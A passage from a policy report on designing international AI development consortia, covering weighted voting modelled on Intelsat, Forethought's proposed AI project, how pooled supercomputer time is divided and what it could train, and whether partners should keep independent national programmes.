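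The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent terms. An assembly of all member states, with one vote each, considered general policy and long-term aims. A board of about 20 governors ran the organisation, with votes weighted by members' use of the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the board divided any excess equally among the others. Small members could share a seat. Five or more from the same region were entitled to one regardless of how much they had invested, though the agreement limited the number of such seats.

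The board could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it; or
- all but three governors supported it, whatever their votes.

The 40% cap alone would have left the United States with a veto, because 40% is more than a third. The agreement removed that veto by allowing a decision to pass if all but three governors supported it. The United States then needed at least three other governors to vote with it to block a decision. The agreement also created a procedure for members that wanted separate satellite systems.

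The United States could have refused these terms, since they needed the approval of members with two-thirds of the quotas. But it had agreed in 1964 to give up influence later in exchange for early control, and it kept that agreement. This is encouraging for smaller partners, though Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AI is growing may be less willing to make such a trade.

### Forethought's plan for an AI Intelsat

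Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's design to an American-led AI project. It proposes nine founders, starting with the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, which Forethought hopes would make it easier for China to join later.

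The plan divides ownership as follows:

- The United States receives 52%.
- The eight other founders receive 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, receive 10%. Half of this is split equally by country and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. Votes would also be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

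Forethought describes the details as "almost certainly off-base" and presents the plan as something to criticise and improve. It defends the American majority as perhaps the best feasible arrangement, because it assumes Washington would not accept less. Even so, 15% of the votes looks low for America's partners, who had 39% at Intelsat in 1964, when they had much less to bargain with. Forethought advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate, as the Europeans did.

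### Working out the two-thirds rule

The protection for smaller founders depends on which shares carry votes. If all shares do, the nine founders together have 67%, just above the two-thirds threshold, and the United States needs 14.7 percentage points from others to reach it. If some shares carry no votes, the two-thirds is calculated from a smaller total, which changes the result.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | Eight other founders | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? | Share of others' votes the US would need under Intelsat's 12.5-point rule |
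|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 15% | No | 26% |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies buy it | 67.5% (52/77) | 19.5% | Yes | 38.5% |
| Only the founders' shares | 78% (52/67) | 22% | Yes | 56% |

The United States can pass the two-thirds test alone once 22% of all shares have no vote. The project might well start in the bottom row of the table. The 10% that goes to non-members probably carries no votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The 23% will have no owners at first, so it will carry no votes either. If countries later bought all of the 23%, the American share of the votes would fall to 58%, but if companies bought more than about half of it, the United States would keep its two-thirds.

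The opposite problem would arise if two-thirds meant two-thirds of all shares, including those that could not vote. The threshold would stay at 66.7 points. With only the founders voting, the United States would need 14.7 of its partners' 15 points, so almost any founder could block a major decision. A treaty should therefore define the total used to calculate a majority.

In the last two rows of the table, the only remaining check is the separate requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Six of the nine would have to approve a major decision, so any four could block it, however few shares they had. But Forethought includes this requirement only in its main proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, so under it the United States could decide alone when to deploy a model and could also amend the treaty.

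### What a smaller partner should ask for

#### A blocking minority

A smaller partner needs a blocking rule that still works when the distribution of votes changes. Intelsat's method, which sets the approval threshold at the largest member's votes plus a margin, does this better than a fixed two-thirds threshold. As the table shows, the United States would always need some allied support under Intelsat's method. Requiring the consent of a certain number of founders gives more protection, and the partners can use both rules.

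A laboratory that waits months for a blocked chip order may fall a generation behind. Intelsat's lower voting threshold after 60 days is a sensible solution for budgets and contracts. It should not apply to releasing weights or amending the agreement, where a hasty decision may be impossible to reverse.

A partner also needs a board seat to use its votes. Forethought would give seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1%. Small members should ask for the right to share a seat, and for a guarantee like Intelsat's that no member loses its representation because new members have diluted its quota.

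#### Reserved matters

Some decisions, most obviously those that impose new financial obligations, should need the consent of every member they affect, however large the majority in favor. Intelsat's members could amend their operating contract if two-thirds of them approved, but no amendment could make a member pay more without its consent.

Decisions about limits on independent work should also require more than a simple majority. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members need the organisation's approval to train models above a certain size, and the organisation can change that limit. The treaty does not list these approvals or changes to the limit as major decisions, so a simple majority would seem to be enough for both. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could then approve its own training runs and refuse everyone else's. A partner that negotiates an exemption should make sure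 that the others cannot narrow it by a simple majority.

#### A dated renegotiation

Forethought would replace its interim terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. This is late for the smaller founders. Forethought expects that much more powerful systems could follow soon after AGI, and by then the leading state may no longer need its partners' chips, money or researchers. The smaller founders should ask for a calendar date a few years after signature, when the leading state is still likely to need their contributions.

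The partners should also decide in advance what happens if the talks fail. Intelsat's interim terms continued until new ones replaced them, which favored the member that most wanted to keep them. An AI agreement could instead provide that the largest member's share of the votes falls to 40% on the agreed date unless the partners have agreed on other terms.

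## Pooling computing power and dividing its use

Once the partners have settled their votes, they must decide where to put the joint programme's chips and how much time each partner may use on them. A partner's fraction of a shared machine's time is its access share. Access shares are easy to define as percentages of hours, but such a percentage does not guarantee a partner the thousands of processors that a large training run needs to use simultaneously for weeks.

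### One site, reserved time or several sites

A jointly owned site is the simplest to operate because its chips are all of one kind, they exchange data over short and very fast links, and one team decides what runs when. But the partners have to pay for the site in advance and wait for it to be built, and the single state that hosts it has physical control over it.

Reserving time on national supercomputers takes less new money and can start sooner. However, these machines serve many research groups through a queue. To start a run on 10,000 processors, the operator has to leave processors idle as they become free until there are enough, while everyone else waits. Engineers must also adapt and test the training software for each machine's processors, which are made by Nvidia in Germany's Jupiter and by AMD in Finland's LUMI.

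There may also be little computing power to reserve. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Italy, one of EFAI's founders, has no publicly known major AI site in operation.

The remaining option is to train one model across several sites. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* recommends a compromise with a few core facilities. It cites a federated learning project by GENCI, France's high-performance computing agency, and the University of Bristol. In federated learning, each centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The data stay in the country, although an expert can sometimes reconstruct parts of them from those changes.

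### Why distance slows training

EUROPA plans to train a model with 400 billion weights. Training it takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 6.4 terabytes in total. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model fills at least 80 chips. These chips exchange intermediate results many times in every training step, so they need to be in the same building.

Partners can, however, place a complete copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data, and then average the adjustments. At two bytes per weight, the adjustments come to 800 gigabytes, which take 64 seconds to send over a line of 100 gigabits per second. If the model uses all its weights for every token (a word or part of a word), a training step on 16 million tokens takes 10,000 H100s about ten seconds. Sites that averaged after every step would spend more than 85% of their time waiting, compared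 with about 6% if they averaged after every 100 steps. EUROPA's design uses only some of the weights for each token, so its steps would be shorter and waiting would take up a larger share of the time.

Averaging less often works, at least for smaller models. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which the sites exchange adjustments only about once every 500 steps. A year later the company Prime Intellect used a similar method on machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights, a fortieth as many as EUROPA's. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and it is hard to predict how much quality a much larger model would lose. Mixed hardware adds to the difficulty because fast sites must either wait for slow ones or take on more of the data.

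A consortium with several sites should therefore run its largest training jobs at one of them and give the others work that needs less communication, such as small experiments, data preparation and testing. The other sites can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They can generate these attempts and send them back as text, which takes little bandwidth.

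### How EuroHPC and LUMI divide a machine

The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Under its current rules, set out in a 2021 regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, and up to 35% for mid-range machines, and receives the same share of each machine's time. The remaining time goes to the host state or, if several states host a machine together, to the group, whose members divide it by agreement.

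The regulation also protects the Union's share from later changes. A state that joins the host group later cannot reduce that share. If an upgrade adds capacity, the Union receives extra time in proportion to what it paid for the upgrade. Partners in an AI consortium could give every founder the same protections.

Researchers from the public sector use the Union's time free of charge, usually after other scientists have reviewed their project. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the Union's time. Having each project reviewed would suit EFAI badly, since its laboratory is meant to choose its own research. EuroHPC JU's governing board can set different rules for projects of strategic importance to the Union. Alternatively, EFAI's founders could contribute hours from their national shares, which they control themselves.

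According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, half of the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to EuroHPC JU and half to the countries in the LUMI consortium, in proportion to what each paid. Finland has 23% of the total, almost half of the countries' part. No partner has its own processors; all users send their jobs to the same machine, and the operator deducts the hours from the relevant country's account. This keeps the hardware busy, but a country with 5% of the hours does not have a fixed 5% of the processors on which it can start a long run.

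The Netherlands joined the LUMI consortium when the supercomputer was already in full operation and still received a national share of its computing time, according to IT4Innovations' *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*. That share presumably came from the half of the computing time that goes to the consortium countries.

Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) puts Norway's contribution to LUMI-AI, the successor to LUMI, at €20.4 million out of a total budget of just over €612 million. This buys slightly more than 3% of the machine, equivalent to using all of it for about 12 days a year. That share will give Norway more computing power than Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. LUMI-AI is due to start in the second half of 2027.

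### The terms for the seven gigafactories

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC JU's rules in January to cover the planned AI gigafactories. Under these terms, the public partners own no part of the machines. Private consortia build and run the sites, and the EU and the states buy guaranteed time on them at an agreed price for five years. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), published in July, contains these terms for each site:

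| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payment, if the next EU budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. Eighteen states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Each pays its share of any site selected on its territory. Agence Europe reports that France, for example, has promised to order computing capacity worth €100 million from a French site. States without a site can also buy computing time.

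The public partners pay by the hour, so their share of the computing time depends on the hourly price. A large site with 40,000 H100-equivalents has 1.75 billion GPU-hours to sell over five years. If the EU and the states pay €400 million, they get about 11% of that time at €2 an hour and 23% at €1. Under the 2021 rule, by contrast, a partner's percentage depends only on how much of the cost it pays. Partners who buy time should therefore agree on a minimum number of hours as well as a budget.

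An operator must try to provide one undivided block of processors for large training runs, but only "on a best-efforts basis", so a public laboratory with a tenth of the hours could wait a long time behind commercial customers. A consortium that wants to train large models needs a firm right to a stated number of processors for a stated number of consecutive days, after a stated notice period.

The call also requires projects in several countries to have at least one site that reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents after expansion, which fits the technical case for one dominant site. If only one site is planned at full size, the EU divides its money among the sites in proportion to their processors. A site with 40,000 processors would receive four-fifths and a partner site with 10,000 would receive one-fifth. If two sites are full-sized, each receives half, even if one is larger.

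The sites will probably open later than advocates of pooling hoped. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Contracts are due in 2027, and operators now have up to 18 months after signing to open the sites, so some may not open until 2028, and then at the smaller initial size. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium ones to 4 February 2027 because some states had not completed their budget procedures.

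### How the Space Station's partners trade time

On the International Space Station, each partner owns the parts it supplied and exchanges some of their use for services from the others. The agreements of 1998 fix the percentages. Russia keeps the full use of its own segment, and the other four partners divide the rest:

| Partner | Use of its own laboratory | Use of the other partners' laboratories | Share of power, crew time and other common supplies |
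|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of the European and of the Japanese one | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | none | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | none | 8.3% |
| Canada | has none | 2.3% of each | 2.3% |

Europe and Japan gave up the use of almost half of their laboratories because these would be useless without American transport, power and life support. Canada earned its 2.3% share by providing the station's robotic arm. The partners can also barter. In exchange for the launch of its laboratory, Columbus, Europe built two connecting modules for NASA, and it later covered its share of the common operating costs with cargo flights.

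An AI consortium could use the same method when partners contribute different things. A state with a large machine could keep 51% of the time and give the rest to the joint programme, in return for chips, electricity or staff from the others. Each partner would know what it owned, and they would not need to price every contribution.

The analogy with the International Space Station fails in two ways. Astronauts can divide their working hours among many small experiments, but a training run cannot use scattered hours of computing time. The station's partners also depend on one another far more than members of an AI consortium do. Europe cannot detach its Columbus laboratory and operate it alone, whereas a state that leaves an AI consortium can keep running its data centre for its own projects.

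### What EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours could train

EFAI's founders are considering 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That is equivalent to about 11,400 processors in constant use, or nearly half of Jupiter's. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* describes EUROPA's award of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC JU's total capacity for one year as reportedly the largest ever for a European AI project. EFAI's founders would reserve a much larger share of Europe's public computing power than that.

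Assume that each processor has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and that training reaches 40% of it. The yearly total is then:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Over five years this comes to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. All of EFAI's public hours until the early 2030s would therefore be enough for one such run and less than half of another. Newer leading models have probably used more, although their developers rarely publish figures. xAI's Colossus provides 100 million GPU-hours in three weeks.

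Libnanews points out that the value of the hours depends on which machines the states offer and whether the laboratory can group enough processors. A 90-day training run that used half of a year's hours would need 23,000 processors, almost all of Jupiter's. It would reach about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. If the states instead offered 2,000 processors at each of several sites, the laboratory could do many experiments but no training run of that size.

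The type of processor matters as much. The next table repeats the calculation with the manufacturers' approximate peak speeds for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training.

| Processor | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | EFAI's total per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X, used in LUMI | 0.4 × 10^15 | 0.6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |
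| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 16 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 29 × 10^26 |

One year's GPU-hours would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's on Rubin chips, but five years' worth would not be enough on the processors now in LUMI. A promise of GPU-hours that does not name the chip can therefore vary in value by a factor of ten, and a state could keep its promise with old machines while reserving the new ones for its own work.

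#### Converting different chips into one unit

No single conversion rate between chips suits every purpose. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*, compares AMD's MI430X, the processor chosen for LUMI-AI, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The AMD chip is almost nine times faster in the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations require, while the Nvidia chip is more than five times faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models.

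The gigafactory call has a formula for this problem. For each number format, a chip's score is

P = 1 / (1/(I × B/f) + 1/C)

where C is its sustained speed in that format and B is its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data. I is a fixed number of operations per byte, from 0.125 for 32-bit numbers to 1 for 4-bit numbers, and f is a fixed factor of 0.001. A chip therefore scores well only if it both calculates and reads data quickly. EuroHPC JU then takes a weighted average over seven formats and divides it by the H100's 501.08, which makes an H100 worth exactly 1.

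The 8-bit and 4-bit formats account for 60% of the weight. On the peak figures that Lilly gives, the MI430X's speed in a single 4-bit format would alone count as about 1.5 H100-equivalents. This weighting is reasonable for sites that will serve many users. A consortium that mainly trains models should give more weight to the 16-bit and 8-bit formats, or its members will receive credit for speed that the joint programme hardly uses.

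### Who pays for power

Colossus draws 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, EFAI's hours would use about 150 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost €15 million at 10 cents each. The electricity bill is small compared with the price of the chips, but it recurs every year and can double in an energy crisis.

Existing bodies divide running costs in different ways. Under EuroHPC JU's 2021 rules, the Union pays up to half of the running costs of the largest machines, and the host state or group pays the rest. Gigafactory operators pay for their own electricity and recover the cost through the price of access, so they bear the risk of rising electricity costs only if that price stays fixed. For reserved time on national machines, sharing the actual electricity cost in proportion to use would be fairest, since the host would otherwise lose money on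 every hour it gave to the joint programme. EFAI's founders have not announced who will pay.

### Who may reclaim time in an emergency

Governments will want to reclaim pooled computing power in a crisis. EuroHPC JU's director must grant the Union direct access when it requests this for health or climate emergencies, crisis management, or cases it considers essential to its security and defence. The 2021 regulation leaves the details to the governing board and does not specify whose computing time is cut. LUMI has a small reserve, called the director's share, for urgent simulations, for example during a pandemic or a threat to national security.

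A training run can survive an interruption, because the operator can save the model and continue later. But "security" is such a broad term that a host state could cite it to stop the joint run and use the processors for a competing national model.

The agreement should therefore require the host to take time from its own share first, including the part it uses for independent work. It should also cap the hours the host may reclaim each year and set a date for returning them. Setting aside a reserve from the start, as LUMI does, would make most interruptions unnecessary.

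### What the host state controls

Whatever the contract provides, the host state can send police into the building, have its courts order the operator to stop, or cut off the electricity. The other partners can sue, but a lawsuit may take longer than the useful life of the chips. Hosting agreements for EuroHPC JU's machines give jurisdiction to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but a consortium with non-EU members would have to use arbitration instead. On the International Space Station, each partner keeps legal control of its own modules and decides whether a proposed use of them is peaceful, so even a partner with a right to 46.7% of another partner's laboratory may be refused a particular use.

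Regular copies are an easy way to protect the partners' access to the model. The full training state of a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 6.4 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in nine minutes. If a second country keeps an up-to-date encrypted copy, a host that seizes the site can delay the project but cannot deprive the others of the model. Forethought has also proposed shut-off switches for the hardware.

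Foreign suppliers are harder to guard against. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the chips, leading models and cloud systems in locally run data centres still come from the United States or remain under American control. The gigafactories will also depend on American technology at first, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware from them. The call requires an EU-controlled company to lead each project and asks bidders to plan for European software within four years of opening, but it makes European chips optional.

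### Disputes over who gets in

Access to the gigafactories was controversial before the call opened. In March 2026 the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium that non-European cloud companies dominated or controlled. The final terms only partly meet this demand. An EU-controlled company must lead the consortium, but American companies may join, and large foreign cloud providers can rent capacity and run it largely on their own terms. Their customers must still pass the site's user screening. A public oversight body must approve access agreements with non-EU organisations that could threaten the Union's security.

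A larger dispute concerns the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to combine the US Department of Energy's supercomputers and data for AI research. Sofi (2026) argued in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (War on the Rocks, March) that the programme had shut out Australia and Britain, which work with the United States on advanced technologies such as quantum computing and autonomous systems under the AUKUS security pact. All 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department in December 2025 were American. The executive order sets out in detail how companies can get access to the supercomputers but mentions international collaboration only vaguely.

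Sofi would let the two allies use cooperative research and development agreements, the route companies use. Projects on agreed priorities would be approved in advance, officials would review exploratory work case by case, and Congress would be notified of very large allocations. A model trained on Australian sonar recordings would remain Australian property, with technical safeguards against American access.

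Sofi says the barrier is political, not technical, but also lists practical obstacles. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so every researcher needs two. Australian start-ups would face more American export rules, and the Australian government might doubt that it would keep control of its data on American machines. Sofi also says the allies' defence models need exaflops of computing power (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), the scale of the department's largest supercomputers, but gives no calculation to support this, so smaller machines might be enough.

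Its evidence of exclusion is stronger, but Genesis is a national programme that the allies had not helped to fund. They could ask for access but, unlike Norway at LUMI-AI, had no share to claim. American policy has not moved in their favour since. In July, shortly after the Fable 5 cut-off, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. The Strategist's *Genesis, the National AI Plan* urges Australia to build its own computing capacity, compatible with Genesis but not dependent on it. Doing so would give Australia both a reason to join a consortium of mid-sized states and a national programme that it would want to protect.

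Britain and Canada tried a looser arrangement. On 30 January 2024 their ministers signed an agreement to look for ways to give researchers and companies in both countries affordable computing power. *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the two governments were still working out how this would work. Britain had promised £1.7 billion for new supercomputers, far more than the C$40 million for research computing in Canada's AI strategy.

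There is no public sign that the agreement led to a shared machine or a quota of computing hours. Both governments turned to national plans instead. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in April 2024. A new British government shelved plans for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh that August and revived them in June 2025. The 2024 agreement did not commit either side to a number of hours, a machine or a date, so neither had anything to enforce when priorities changed.

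## Deciding whether partners may keep independent programmes

Once partners know how many GPU-hours the joint programme needs, they can decide how much computing power each may keep for independent work. Some proposals would ban independent work at the frontier, and others would allow it without restriction. In a federation, partners share only the expensive base model and leave everything else to each country.

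### The case for a single developer

Regulators usually test a model after training, but Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, argue that a model could acquire dangerous abilities during training, so somebody must be able to watch the run and abort it. They think this requires a central facility. They also think developers that build safer, more limited systems will lose customers to those that give their models more computing power and connect them to the internet. Without rivals, the facility could prove each model safe before starting on a more capable one.

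Forethought makes a similar case for a coalition of democracies. The proposed project would train models with perhaps three to ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use, to get far enough ahead that it could pause for a few months at critical points. It could also ban especially dangerous uses, and keeping the weights secure would be easier. Forethought accepts that a monopoly could reduce innovation and invite abuses of power, and calls its preference tentative.

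How much independent work a single developer would rule out depends on the training compute limit. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a later version of the MAGIC plan, would prohibit outside training above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s can reach that in about a month, so a serious national language model would probably exceed it. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Members could exceed it with the project's approval, under oversight to verify that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research itself. EFAI's founders are considering a total of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP of computing time over five years, so they could promise to respect Forethought's limit today without cancelling any of it.

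Belfield proposes reaching a single frontier project without a ban. His American-led partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and then absorb other frontier projects. Chip makers would sell their newest processors first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership. When the next generation arrived, the partnership would pass the older processors on to licensed companies and agencies. Other developers could still train smaller models or adapt the joint one. Partners may find this easier to accept than MAGIC, since they would not have to close their own projects until the joint programme had succeeded. Belfield admits that his plan would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one and could push everyone towards the same training method.

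### The case for parallel work

Germany, an EFAI founder, has its own programme in which teams compete for funding. According to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, each team can receive up to €25 million in stages, and the agency drops some teams after every round. In autumn 2028 it will help up to three winners raise as much as €1 billion each. Together, the winners could have about three times the resources announced for EFAI's first phase. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) reports that Jano Costard, who leads SPRIND's challenges, thinks global competition is moving too fast to wait for other players.

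Supporters of parallel work expect rival teams to catch one another's mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single one, and they mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative design.

National programmes also give partners a fallback if a consortium fails. AI Central points out that the European Commission gave its entire Frontier AI Grand Challenge prize to EUROPA and has no fallback if that group fails. A national developer can provide one, but it may not stay independent for long. Germany lost Aleph Alpha as an independent developer when the Canadian company Cohere bought it in April 2026, although no consortium had asked Germany to give it up.

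A partner also needs a fallback in case the strongest member takes control. In Belfield's partnership, the US government would probably make the decisions and consult its allies, who could object or leave. The right to leave is much less useful to a state that has closed its own laboratory and lost its engineers.

### The case for sharing only the base

In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose that a small coalition of mid-sized states jointly build and own computing power, data, models and applications. They suggest a 36-month timetable and pilots in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and biosecurity monitoring. They cite a recent cross-border prototype as evidence that this is feasible. The prototype supports the technical claim, but states would still have to agree to pay for the shared system every year.

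Project Tapestry's version has a clearer boundary, with a common base model and national derivatives. Abecassis and colleagues favour a similar division inside their partnership, where the joint body would pay for the general model and companies in member countries would adapt it and build products on it, much as private firms rely on public roads and utilities.

The saving from sharing a base model depends on how much it costs to adapt. Suppose seven partners split the cost of a base model, which is 100, and each spends another 10 on its own version. Each pays about 24 instead of the 110 it would pay alone, a saving of 78%. If adaptation costs as much as the base model, each pays about 114 instead of 200 and saves only 43%. Adaptation could plausibly cost that much, because post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, has become much more expensive since 2025, according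 to Leicht.

### Doubts about consortia in general

Leicht's essay *The Moonshot* describes a joint project in such detail that readers could mistake it for a recommendation. He offers it both to readers who want a plan and to those who will take what the project would require as proof that it could never work.

The plan leaves little room for national programmes. The project would spend about $25 billion to buy the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and would take over public supercomputers from the scientists who now use them. Leicht rejects any smaller effort. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, a model that trails them is no substitute, and that if it does not restrict them, importing them is cheaper.

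He then concludes that governments will not find $500 billion, so he falls back on the access agreements he prefers, together with American investment and faster use of AI. He would also encourage companies that stay a few months behind the frontier, as long as governments treat this as ordinary economic policy and not as one big project. He would therefore leave national developers in place for now.

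Leicht is too dismissive of smaller projects because he gives little weight to continuity of service. A ministry that has lost access to its foreign supplier would rather have a year-old model than none. Abecassis and colleagues add that even a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with trained researchers, good datasets and data centres.

The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pooling that twelve states achieved with CERN. That is a fair criticism of their scale, but it doesn't support a ban on independent work, because CERN's members kept their national laboratories.

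### Whether independent work drains the joint programme

Suppose the G7 countries other than the United States pooled the 79,000 H100-equivalents that the Blueprint counts for October 2025. They use them for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated size of Grok 4's. At the same chip speed and 40% utilisation as in the calculation for EFAI, the run takes:

10^27 ÷ (79,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about one year

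If the partners keep half of their chips for themselves, training the joint model takes two years instead of one. The Blueprint projects that the cost of the leading run will grow 2.4-fold in the extra year, so the joint model would be well behind when finished.

The same run needs about 690 million H100-hours, so the calculation is easy to repeat for current plans. The minimum sizes of the seven gigafactories total 220,000 H100-equivalents at first and 600,000 after expansion.

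| Pool of computing power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP if all is pooled | Time if half is held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 1 year | 2 years |
| EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year | 11,400 | 7 years | 14 years |
| Public purchases at the gigafactories, first phase, at €2 an hour | 22,800 | 3.5 years | 7 years |
| All seven gigafactories at their initial size | 220,000 | 4 months | 9 months |
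| All seven gigafactories after expansion | 600,000 | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Leicht's project, with 3 million Blackwell chips | 6.75 million | 4 days | 9 days |

The row for public purchases assumes that the EU spends €1 billion over five years and the states match that amount. EFAI's row treats each processor as an H100, although the states have not specified the machines. All the times are minimums, because developers also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts.

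Holding back half of partners' computing power matters most when the pool is only just large enough for the task. EFAI could not train such a model in a useful time even if its founders kept their promise in full, while Leicht's project would lose only a few days if partners held back half. The size of the training run matters too. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030 if past growth continued. All seven expanded gigafactories together would need 26 years for that run, so a ban on independent work would not put it within Europe's reach.

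The Blueprint's count is also uncertain. If the dataset behind it covers 10–20% of the chips in these countries, as it does worldwide, the true total is five to ten times higher and the run would take five to ten weeks. But much of that extra capacity would belong to companies, and governments cannot pool it simply by signing an agreement.

#### What the retained chips do

The joint programme could not always have had the chips that are used outside it. Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia processors, according to AI Central. That is more than the 11,400 that EFAI's hours represent. The lenders backed a company with its own customers and might not have lent the money to a non-profit laboratory.

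Public machines are different because they already have users. A senior Commission official told journalists that demand had saturated the existing infrastructure, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. More hours for a joint model therefore mean fewer for universities and other researchers. States currently hold back far more than half of the capacity, since EUROPA's prize is at most 2.5% of EuroHPC JU's total.

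EFAI's founders are also pursuing new chips separately. Germany and Italy support bids for large gigafactories, while Finland, France and Poland are competing for medium ones. The Brussels Times lists 18 signatories of the joint purchasing agreement, and the Netherlands and Luxembourg are not among them. If these two countries want to contribute time on the new machines, they will have to buy that time separately.

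Some independent work helps the joint programme. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, at the Paris summit, BMW, Siemens and Mistral agreed to develop models for vehicle design and safety simulation, and that Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on low-emission aircraft. Companies like these could become customers for a good general model.

Competition for people is probably the more serious drain, because a senior researcher cannot run two laboratories, whereas an operator can move a processor between projects in minutes. Leicht's plan needs about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. EFAI will start hiring in 2027, while SPRIND's teams are still competing.

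A consortium would need records to measure the drain on the joint programme, and it could easily start keeping them. Usage logs would show how partners used the chips they retained and whether the joint programme could have used them. The laboratory should also record how many candidates turn down its job offers and join a national programme instead.

### When holding back is rational

A partner may hold back computing power even when everyone would gain from pooling it. Suppose partners A and B each have ten units. A unit used at home is worth 1 to its owner. Both partners can use the model that the joint programme produces, so a unit used there is worth 0.8 to each of them, or 1.6 in total. Each partner either pools everything or holds back five units. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second under three sets of conditions.

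| Choices | Both may use the joint model fully | Access in proportion to contribution | Full access, but the model needs all 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pool everything | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | 16, 16 |
| A pools, B holds back half | 12, 17 | 12, 11 | 0, 5 |
| A holds back half, B pools | 17, 12 | 11, 12 | 5, 0 |
| Both hold back half | 13, 13 | 9, 9 | 5, 5 |

With full access for both, A does better by holding back, regardless of what B does. It gets 17 instead of 16 if B pools, and 13 instead of 12 if B does not. B is in the same position, so both hold back and get 13 each. A larger group does not solve the problem. With seven partners, a pooled unit would create 5.6 in total, but its owner would receive only 0.8 and would still prefer to keep it.

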